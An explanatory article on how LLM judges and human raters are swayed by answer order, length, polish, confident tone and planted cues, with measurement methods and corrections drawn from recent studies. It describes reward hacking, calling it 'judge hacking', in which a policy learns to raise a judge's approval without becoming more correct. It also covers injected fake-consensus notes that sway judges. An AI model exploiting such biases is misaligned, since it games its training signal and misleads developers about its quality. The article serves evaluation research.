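# How AI Judges and Human Raters Are Swayed by Order, Style, Flattery and Bad Reasoning

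## What is an AI judge, and when is its approval unearned?

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that grades text written by another model. It reads a question and one or more answers, then gives a score or picks the better answer. Developers use these scores and choices to evaluate or train models. They used to collect them from human raters, and many now use both human raters and LLM judges. Both make mistakes, some of which follow a pattern. For example, a judge may favour an answer because it is long or because it comes first. Approval is *unearned* when it comes from a feature of the answer, or of its presentation, that has no bearing on the criterion the judge is meant to apply.

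If the answer to a question is a number or a letter from A to D, a short program can check it against an answer key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for LLM judges by pointing to questions that have no answer key, such as a request for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii. Older metrics that measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer don't help much either, since two good posts can share almost no wording. Standard knowledge tests also did a poor job of telling a raw language model from an assistant built on it, even though people strongly preferred the assistant. So someone has to read the answers, and having people do it is slow and expensive.

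On the 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts (mostly graduate students) on 85% of the comparisons in which neither side called a tie. Two humans agreed on 81%. Two judges choosing at random would have agreed on half, so these figures look somewhat better than they are; a later section covers agreement corrected for chance. Judges can also agree and be wrong, for example when the human raters and the LLM judge both favor long answers.

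The verdicts have several uses. On Chatbot Arena, a public site that Zheng and colleagues set up, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month, and votes like these produce a leaderboard. A company can run the same comparison privately between two candidate versions of its assistant and release the winner. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers to one question, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Finally, the scores can serve as the reward in training, where a biased verdict changes the model itself rather than just misleading people who read a leaderboard.

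### Ways of asking for a verdict

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question or calls a tie. In pointwise scoring, it gives a single answer a number. *JudgeStealer* (2026) adds a listwise format, in which the judge ranks a whole set of answers. Pairwise comparison is good at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 pairs for six models to 1,770 for sixty. Pointwise scoring scales better, though Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to shift more when the judge model is replaced. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging dominates preference collection, while pointwise scoring matters where the score has to be meaningful on its own, as in marking a student's solution. Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order, can occur only in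 formats that show several answers at once, and is covered in its own section.

The other big choice is whether to give the judge a known correct answer to compare against. A judge without one is *reference-free*. Zheng and colleagues tested the difference on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 trials. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of the 20. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it still failed in 6, often by repeating a mistake from the answers it was grading. When it wrote its solution separately, before seeing any answers, and was then given that solution as a reference, it failed in 3. The reference was GPT-4's own work, so in some of these cases it could evidently solve the problem and went wrong only when it was shown a wrong answer.

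That is a tiny sample from an old model, but newer work also finds that a reference helps. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had 11 open models rate answers from 1 to 5, took the higher-rated answer of each pair as the judge's choice, and compared the choices with human labels. Average accuracy was 67.8% without a reference and 73.6% with one. Even with a reference, the judge still gets roughly one comparison in four wrong, and for much open-ended work no reference exists.

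### From verdicts to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's preferences into a training signal. Lambert (2025) describes the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They show raters pairs of answers, record which one each rater prefers, and use the records to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score. Its training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. The language model, now called the *policy*, then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make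 high-scoring text more likely. No person needs to read these new answers. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that the policy can over-optimise it, raising the score past the point where it still tracks what people wanted.

An LLM judge can replace the reward model, with the criteria written in a prompt instead of implicit in thousands of comparisons. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classifies this as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which saves the cost of human labelling but introduces the labelling model's biases. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion True or False, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria marked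 True, divided by the sum of the positive weights. The policy writes eight answers to each question, and the training algorithm, GRPO, favours the answers that score higher than the others. If all eight get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that question.

This last detail has an odd consequence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced True/False with a rating from 0 to 10, one of their judges, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, became less accurate in all four settings. The policies that trained on its ratings nonetheless came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the finer scale broke ties. So a more accurate judge is not automatically a better trainer. (The final grades came from another, stronger LLM, so "ahead" here means ahead in the view of a different judge.)

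### The change-one-feature test

You can test whether a judge's approval is unearned by changing one feature of an answer that is irrelevant to the criterion, keeping the quality the same, and asking the judge to evaluate it again. Any change in the verdict is then due to that feature.

An LLM judge may also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. To account for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent every original prompt twice in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They tested seven LLM judges and eight *typed decision models*, which are mostly language models refitted to return a probability for each option instead of text. Their measure, the *excess*, is the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added, minus the share that change when the same prompt is sent again. They call an effect a bias only if the lower end of the excess's 95% interval is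 above 5 verdicts in 100.

The typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests when raw changes were counted, but in only three after the subtraction. Lukassen and colleagues also added a sentence giving one of the two assistants a minority identity and, as a control in other prompts, a sentence calling it a software engineer. In the typed decision models, the median excess was 3 in 100 for the identity sentence and 4 in 100 for the control. Any extra sentence seems to disturb a few verdicts, and they detected no additional effect from the identity.

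The effect of a cue also depends on which answer gets it. The typed decision models tended to mark down an answer with an invented citation, so the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. Testing the citation only on the worse answer would have shown an improvement.

A judge that approves everything passes this test perfectly, so a second test is needed in which the quality changes and the verdict should change with it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), not to be confused with the 2023 paper of a similar title, reports one. The experimenters took conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with rubrics, and reversed the response while keeping the conversation and the criterion the same, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in 37.7% of 493 valid pairs. Some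 of the misses may come from vague criteria or badly made reversals, as noted in the paper, but probably not most of them.

### Why "quality held fixed" is hard to guarantee

Unearned approval is easy to identify for some cues. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) adds a bracketed note claiming that 96% of previous reviewers rated the response as high-quality, and leaves the answer itself unchanged. The note cannot have made the answer any better. However, a judge that can't tell which answer is right might reasonably treat other people's opinions as weak evidence, and it has no way to tell that the reviewers are fictional.

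Length, tone and confidence are harder to test, because changing them means rewriting the answer, which can also change its quality. Researchers usually have an LLM do the rewriting. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) makes minimal rewrites that remove the feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one. *Inside the Unfair Judge* has people check that its rewrites don't measurably change how good the answers seem. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues largely gave up on testing whether judges favour their own writing, because they saw no easy way to put an answer into another model's style without altering its quality.

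Lukassen and colleagues have the same problem with their largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%, but they cannot say how much of the drop is due to tone. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was better only in clarity and coherence, which a cheerful or fearful rewrite can easily spoil. The researchers raise a similar doubt about the citations, some of which were implausible, so the models may have been right to mark them down.

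In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how much a careless rewrite can mislead. They asked GPT-4o to change one feature of film reviews and nothing else, but it also corrected spelling. To show the effect, they planted typos only in reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's score from a reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The rise came from the corrected spelling, but a naive reading would attribute it to the new opening letter.

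Their remedy is to rewrite the answer twice and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of zero. On average, the method works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature under test. These assumptions seem fine for spelling. They are less convincing for confidence, because making an answer more confident tends to remove qualifications, while making it less confident tends to add them, so the changes in content don't cancel. Still, the correction can be large. For several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found that length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggests.

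### Bias, selection and training

A judge with a fixed bias skews its scores the same way for everything it grades. If it overrates confident answers, it will approve some confident wrong ones in a batch that nobody has tailored to it.

Selection makes this worse, even if the judge and the model that writes the answers stay the same. If the model writes sixteen answers to a question and only the judge's favourite is kept, that answer will tend to be more confident than the average of the sixteen. The same happens when a company keeps whichever version of its assistant wins more comparisons. Nobody has to aim for confidence, because the answers already vary in how confident they are and the judge favours the more confident ones.

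Training makes the search systematic. Confident answers earn more reward, the policy shifts towards them, and the next round of answers starts from the shifted policy. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that the optimisation loop can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring. *Judge hacking*, which a later section examines, occurs when a policy learns in this way to raise a judge's acceptance without becoming more correct. This doesn't require intent either, because the algorithm makes rewarded text more likely whether or not the policy represents the judge or the idea of fooling it.

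### A hundred answers

Measuring this requires *gold labels*, which are verdicts that researchers treat as true. The best ones come from answers that a program can check, or from careful experts with no time limit. Researchers often use weaker labels. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used the majority vote of three stronger LLMs, so any error that two of the three shared ended up in the gold labels.

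With gold labels, we can measure two rates that a single accuracy figure can hide. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. When Zhang and colleagues had judges give the verdict before the written critique instead of after it, the judges became more lenient, accepting more of both the good and the bad responses.

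Now take 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. The judge accepts 90% of the correct ones, which is 54, and 40% of the 40 wrong ones, which is 16. It approves 70 answers in total. Correctness is the criterion and 16 of the approved answers lack it, so count those 16 approvals as unearned. (The count is rough. Some of the 16 may be plain slips that no particular feature caused, and some of the 54 may have got through on their looks while also being correct.)

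Suppose next that selection or training makes the wrong answers more convincing and nothing else changes. The false positive rate rises from 40% to 80%.

| | Correct and approved | Wrong and approved | All approved | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate 40% | 54 | 16 | 70 | 77% |
| False positive rate 80% | 54 | 32 | 86 | 63% |

Approval has risen 16 points, from 70 to 86, but the number of correct answers is still 60. Approval carried some information at first, because an approved answer was correct 77% of the time, compared with 60% for an answer picked at random. Now the figure is 63%, hardly better than random. Although the judge's model and prompt haven't changed, a false positive rate measured on the first batch of answers would be badly wrong for the second. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether the answers improved.

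## Does the order of the answers change the verdict?

Order is the easiest feature to study with the change-one-feature test, because nobody has to rewrite an answer. You show the judge two answers, then swap them and ask again. You don't need gold labels either, since picking the answer shown first both times is inconsistent whichever answer is better. As with other cues, you also have to measure how often the verdict changes when you repeat the same prompt.

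### Three measures

The *flip rate* is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the two answers swap places. *Aggregate position bias* is |P(first wins) − 0.5|, where P(first wins) is the share of verdicts, across both orders, that favor the answer in the first slot. It ranges from 0 for a judge with no overall lean to 0.5 for one that always picks the same slot. *Test-retest reliability* is a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same pair in the same order again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compute it as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

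Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 questions and never calls a tie. X wins 70 times when its answer comes first and 50 times when it comes second. The first slot therefore wins 70 verdicts in one order and 50 in the other (those are Y's wins), or 120 of 200, and the aggregate bias is 0.10. These totals don't tell you how many pairs flipped. Both rows of this table fit them:

| | X wins in both orders | Y wins in both orders | First slot wins in both orders | Second slot wins in both orders | Flip rate |
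|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest flips | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Most flips | 20 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 80% |

In the bottom row, 80 of the 100 verdicts depend on the slot, but the judge favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others, so most of the bias cancels out. When the judge has to pick a winner, the aggregate bias is half the difference between the two slot columns, divided by the total number of pairs, so it can never be more than half the flip rate.

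Test-retest reliability can't detect order bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. A judge that tosses a coin has no aggregate bias and a reliability of zero, but its verdict still flips 50% of the time when the answers are swapped. You need the flip rate to see that order might matter, and test-retest reliability to see how much of the flipping is noise.

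### The experiments of 2023

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of their 80 questions, so that the two answers would be very similar. Three judges then evaluated each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
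| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The few remaining outputs had the wrong format. The researchers also renamed the assistants in the prompt to separate the effect of position from that of the name. This made almost no difference to GPT-4. Claude-v1 became consistent in 56.2% of cases, and its remaining bias mostly favored the second position, so part of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

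The test is deliberately harsh, and even people couldn't always tell the answers apart. But the judges were free to call a tie, and they always did when the two answers were identical. Slight differences in wording were enough to stop them from calling one. With GPT-4 as the judge, a new version of an assistant that was always placed before the old one would get many wins it hadn't earned.

Wang, Li and colleagues also found that year, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, that pairwise verdicts can change substantially with the order of the answers, according to Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *DIAL*. Wang, Li and colleagues proposed asking for scores in both orders and averaging them.

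### How much order matters in newer judges

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured aggregate bias on MT-Bench, the questions from the 2023 study, using 2,391 comparisons with expert labels. It ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. They measured flip rates there and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs whose labels mark objective correctness. Here are seven of the judges:

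| Judge | Aggregate bias, MT-Bench | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
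| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the two most repeatable judges in the study, but they also have the largest aggregate bias. Someone who checked only repeatability would have picked the two most biased judges. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox", though it follows directly from what the two measures count.

Minimax M2.7 flips almost as often as Qwen. By a rough calculation from the study's self-consistency figures, rerunning each model with the answers in the same order would change about 1 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts and about 11 in 100 of Minimax's. So nearly all of Qwen's flips come from the order, while more than half of Minimax's could be noise.

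The aggregate column may partly measure how often a judge calls ties. Four of the seven judges in the table have a bias greater than half their flip rate, which is impossible if every verdict names a winner. The likely explanation is ties, which MT-Bench allows. If a tie counts as the first answer not winning, a judge that favors neither position and calls a tie 20% of the time picks the first answer in 40% of its verdicts and gets a "bias" of 0.10. The flip rates don't have this problem, and together with the repeatability figures they still support the conclusion about Qwen.

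The study also doesn't show whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Its researchers predicted that three models built to reason would score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did; GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. However, they had switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 to keep the judges comparable, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a small budget of 128 tokens. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same problem, since Pro had 128 tokens for reasoning and Flash had none. Reasoning can't be the only factor, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.004 without it.

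### Close calls

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes order matter more. The study ran 15 AI judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models, for more than 150,000 evaluations. The position bias it found was not due to chance, and its size varied a lot between judges and between tasks. The bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on the length of the texts in the prompt.

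Order should matter most when the two answers are close in quality, because a slight bias towards the first one is then enough to decide the verdict. Zheng and colleagues chose near-identical answers for this reason, and found position bias less prominent in some other comparisons.

The JudgeBench results suggest that a large gap in quality reduces flips only if the judge can detect it. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, the gap is large, but a judge that can't solve the problem can't see it. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less there than on MT-Bench, probably because they could usually tell which answer was right, whereas many MT-Bench pairs come down to taste.

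Order influences the verdict most in close comparisons, which are also the ones that matter most. This is a problem for anyone who uses a judge to compare two strong models.

### Which slot gains?

All three judges in the 2023 experiment leaned towards the first answer under the default prompt, but three newer judges leaned towards the second. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection with human ratings, and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order in 329 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second in 273 of them and whichever came first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs, and it picked whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 order-dependent pairs and leaned mildly towards the second summary.

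*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the opposite for GPT-4o-mini. Yagubyan used 29 questions, from coding to ethics, and ran each comparison 50 times. GPT-4o-mini chose answer A in most runs on 21 questions (p = 0.024), which he interprets as a preference for the answer shown first. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is compatible with chance.

GPT-4o-mini appears to favour the first answer on general questions and the second on summaries, but I would not put much weight on the first finding. Yagubyan randomises the order across the 50 trials, and his paper uses "Response A" both for the answer shown first and for one fixed set of answers. If the tallies follow the fixed set, GPT-4o-mini may only have preferred one model's answers. Even if both findings are right, the task may not explain the difference, because the prompts and the temperature also differed. Temperature, which controls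 how random a model's output is, was 1.0 for Yagubyan and 0 for the summaries.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gives better evidence that the setting matters. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that its verdict flipped with the order on 12.3% of pairs, with an unremarkable aggregate bias of 0.041. On summaries, the second slot won nearly 800 pairs outright. The summaries may have been hard to tell apart, and the prompt, which allowed the judge to output only a single letter, may also have contributed. A position-bias figure from one task is a poor guide to the bias on another, so it is worth measuring again on your own task with your own prompt.

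### Human raters and possible causes

People show order effects too. Zheng and colleagues mention in passing that studies of human decision-making have found a preference for certain positions, but they did not test their own raters for it.

Later models mostly leave out order bias in human raters. DIAL and BayesJudge, two statistical models that combine human and LLM verdicts, include a term for order for each LLM judge but none for the human raters. This is reasonable for SummEval, because the human labels started out as scores for individual summaries, but when humans vote between two answers, the absence of order bias is only an assumption. If human raters also favour the answer in a particular position, a judge that shares their preference will look more accurate than it is.

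Zheng and colleagues suspected two causes of order bias in LLM judges but left the question to future work. One is the training data, which might, for example, contain more comparisons in which the better answer comes first. The other is the architecture. Most language models process text from left to right, so the first answer can affect how the model processes the second, but not the other way around.

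The architecture makes the two answer positions unequal, but it can't fully explain the bias. Judges that all read from left to right range from almost no position bias to a very strong one, and they don't all favor the same position. Something in the training or the prompt must determine which position a judge favors. One small identified example is Claude-v1's preference for the name "Assistant A".

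### Judging both orders

The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. An answer then can't win because of its slot alone, but the method doubles the number of calls and turns some verdicts into ties. In the example with models X and Y, the top row of the table gives 50 wins for X, 30 for Y and 20 ties. The bottom row gives 20 wins for X, none for Y and 80 ties. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries, the rule would turn about 800 pairs into ties. These ties look the same as real ones, so the final tally doesn't show whether the judge found the answers equal or followed the slot. Reporting the flip rate next to the result solves this problem.

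You can also average the two verdicts, counting a win in each order as half a win. This keeps more of the data but hides more, because X's average win rate is 60% in both rows of the table.

Asking the judge only once, with the answers assigned to slots at random, takes less compute. Zheng and colleagues recommend this for large samples, where the advantage of the slot averages out. It is fine for a leaderboard with thousands of comparisons, but each individual verdict can still be biased by order, so it is a poor choice when each verdict decides which answer a user sees.

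Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed an average of 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Repeating the trials removes noise, but if the order stays the same and the first answer has an advantage every time, the vote converges on the biased verdict.

Zheng and colleagues also tried putting three sample judgments in the prompt (A better, B better, a tie), and GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. The longer prompt made each call four times as expensive, which is more than it costs to ask twice. They were also unsure whether the examples would introduce new biases, and they warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". The warning applies to swapping too, because an answer that wins because it is longer will win in either position.

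### Scoring answers one at a time

Pointwise scoring avoids order effects because the judge scores each answer separately, but the scores may not separate two good answers. In Yagubyan's experiment, the two answers to each question averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The mean gap between them was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets of answers. When the same judges had to compare the answers directly, they still picked winners, and on many questions their choice was the same almost every time.

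Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can turn a weak or non-existent preference into a verdict. Another possibility is that direct comparison picked up real differences that the scores couldn't show, because both averages were above 9 and left little room at the top of the scale. His data can't show which explanation is right because he had no gold labels. Pointwise scoring removes position bias, but when two answers are close, it may also remove much of the information about which is better.

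### Putting order into the model

If the aim is to rank models and not to settle individual pairs, you can estimate the order effect and subtract it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking, gives each model i a score sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), with the same function σ as in reward-model training. Cai and colleagues use a version with one extra term for each judge:

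log(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ + a·b

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers i, a is +1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b is the judge's order effect. If b is positive, the judge leans towards the answer that comes first. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of p, which is zero when p is one half.

X won 70% of the time from the first slot, a log-odds of 0.85, and 50% from the second, a log-odds of 0. Half their sum, 0.42, is the difference in scores between X and Y, and half their difference, also 0.42, is b. With b removed, X beats Y 60.4% of the time. Simple averaging gave 60%, so the model makes almost no difference here.

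With a strong order effect it gains you a lot. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging the two orders always keeps the right winner but pulls the win rate towards one half, and more strongly as b grows. BayesJudge estimates an equivalent parameter for its three judges, which makes it possible to work out how much averaging would hide. Suppose a judge would prefer one summary 73% of the time if order had no effect:

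| Judge | Odds of picking the second of two equally good summaries | Win rate after averaging both orders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.2 to 1 | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 to 1 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 110 to 1 | 51% |

These figures are rough because they leave out ties and rest on fitted estimates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, averaging makes a clear preference look like a draw. You could in principle recover the 73%, but only with a very large sample, because hardly any verdicts reflect quality.

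The order term also saves calls, because not every pair has to appear in both orders. Zhang, Meng and colleagues point out that a single order can't separate preference from bias. This is true of each pair on its own, but three linked pairs can separate the two. If X always appears before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z, the statistical model requires X's lead over Y plus Y's lead over Z to equal X's lead over Z. Each observed log-odds includes one b, so adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the scores and leaves exactly one b. Any loop of three models can be used to estimate b in this way. The estimate relies entirely on the assumption that leads add up, so if Z does unusually well against X, that will be counted as an order effect. Running a few pairs in both orders guards against this and adds few calls.

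Swapping the order of answers in a few pairs seems to be enough to correct for order effects. Cai and colleagues used five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, to predict held-out human preferences on three datasets. In one condition, only 5% of pairs were swapped from a fixed order. A statistical model that pooled the verdicts and ignored order got markedly worse, while models with an order term stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

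Because b is a single number for each judge, it can't represent the judge in the bottom row of the first table, which picks the first slot on some questions and the second on others. If a benchmark mixes tasks on which a judge favors different slots, the fitted b may be close to zero even though a large share of the verdicts depend on the order. You could fit a separate b for each task, but then each task would need enough comparisons of its own, preferably including some swapped pairs.

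## Do length, polish and a confident tone win approval?

An answer's position isn't part of its content, so it shouldn't affect the rating. The effects of length, formatting and tone are harder to assess because these features often accompany quality. A longer answer may cover more, and a model may sound more confident when it has the facts right. *Fluency bias* is a tendency to favour answers that are longer, smoother, better formatted, more confident or more familiar when the quality is the same.

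### Why people trust fluent text

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in text *processing fluency*. People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to read or when they have seen it before. They also tend to treat confidence as a sign of competence. These habits work fairly well between people, since someone who knows a subject usually talks about it more smoothly than someone who doesn't. A language model can write smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so its smoothness is a much weaker sign of accuracy.

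Raters also have a practical reason to rely on polish, because they can notice a clumsy sentence as they read but have to look up a date or a dosage to check it.

### Confidence and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) began by asking which flaws lower a rating. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group rated the same texts for quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

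The crowdworkers' general impression of a text also affected the errors they marked. Some texts, included as an attention check, answered a different prompt from the one shown. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although they were instructed to judge facts independently of the prompt.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. These instructions could change the true number of errors as well as the tone, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The crowdworkers generally missed factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the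 researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers knew what they were testing and could see the tone of each text, so their own count is not a perfect standard. Still, a comparison with careful checking is much better evidence than the correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rating. As Hosking and colleagues point out, that correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raises the rating or whether good answers simply sound more assertive.

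Complex, technical language, by contrast, did not win answers undeserved trust in this experiment. The crowdworkers reported about the same rate of factual errors in simple and complex answers, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

In the same study, Llama 2 13B, which its developers had trained on human preferences with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The preference training may be the reason, but this is only one model, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

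### What short answers and bad grammar cost

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared factual errors with other flaws. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. The versions differed in length, number of factual errors and quality of English. For a question about stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

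The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude-1. Their pairwise choices gave each version an Elo rating, as in chess. A version that leads another by d points has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) against it, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
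|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Three minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, but the 55-point gap means the long answers would win only 58% of the time. The experts rated the short correct answers much higher. GPT-4 agreed with the experts when the errors were major, but it preferred long answers with minor errors to short correct ones.

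Grammar produced the starkest result. Both LLM judges rated correct answers in bad English below answers with major factual errors. The experts did the opposite, by 216 points. (They judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are rough.)

GPT-4 apparently gave too little weight to the errors it identified, whereas the crowdworkers probably missed many errors. In its written explanations, GPT-4 sometimes identified major errors but still preferred the long answer. When Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became better at penalising factual errors, while the crowdworkers did not improve significantly.

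The longer answers deserved some of their advantage, because the prompt for the LLM judges listed level of detail among the criteria, and a 100-word answer has room for more detail than a 50-word one. To isolate the effect of length, a test has to add words without adding information.

### Padding and real detail

Zheng and colleagues tested whether padding sways AI judges, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased copy before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did in two (8.7%).

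Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, used subtler padding than a repeated list. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer (64 words on average) to each of 50 questions, then an expanded version (178 words on average) that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers of about 485 words to about 40% of their length. In these pairs the longer answer is more complete, so a good judge should prefer it.

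| Judge | Net preference for the longer answer, expanded pairs | Preferred the complete answer, truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Net preference is the share of pairs the longer answer won minus the share the shorter one won. All five judges favored answers that were genuinely more complete, but three also favored elaboration that was meant to add no value.

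Soumik describes Claude Sonnet 4 as preferring concise answers, but the evidence is weak. The model's score of −0.12 means that the shorter answer won only six more of the 50 pairs than the longer one. The preference also disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which moved Claude Sonnet 4's score to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26.

The positive figures have problems too. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not a padded one. A judge could also reasonably prefer elaboration that makes an explanation clearer without adding facts.

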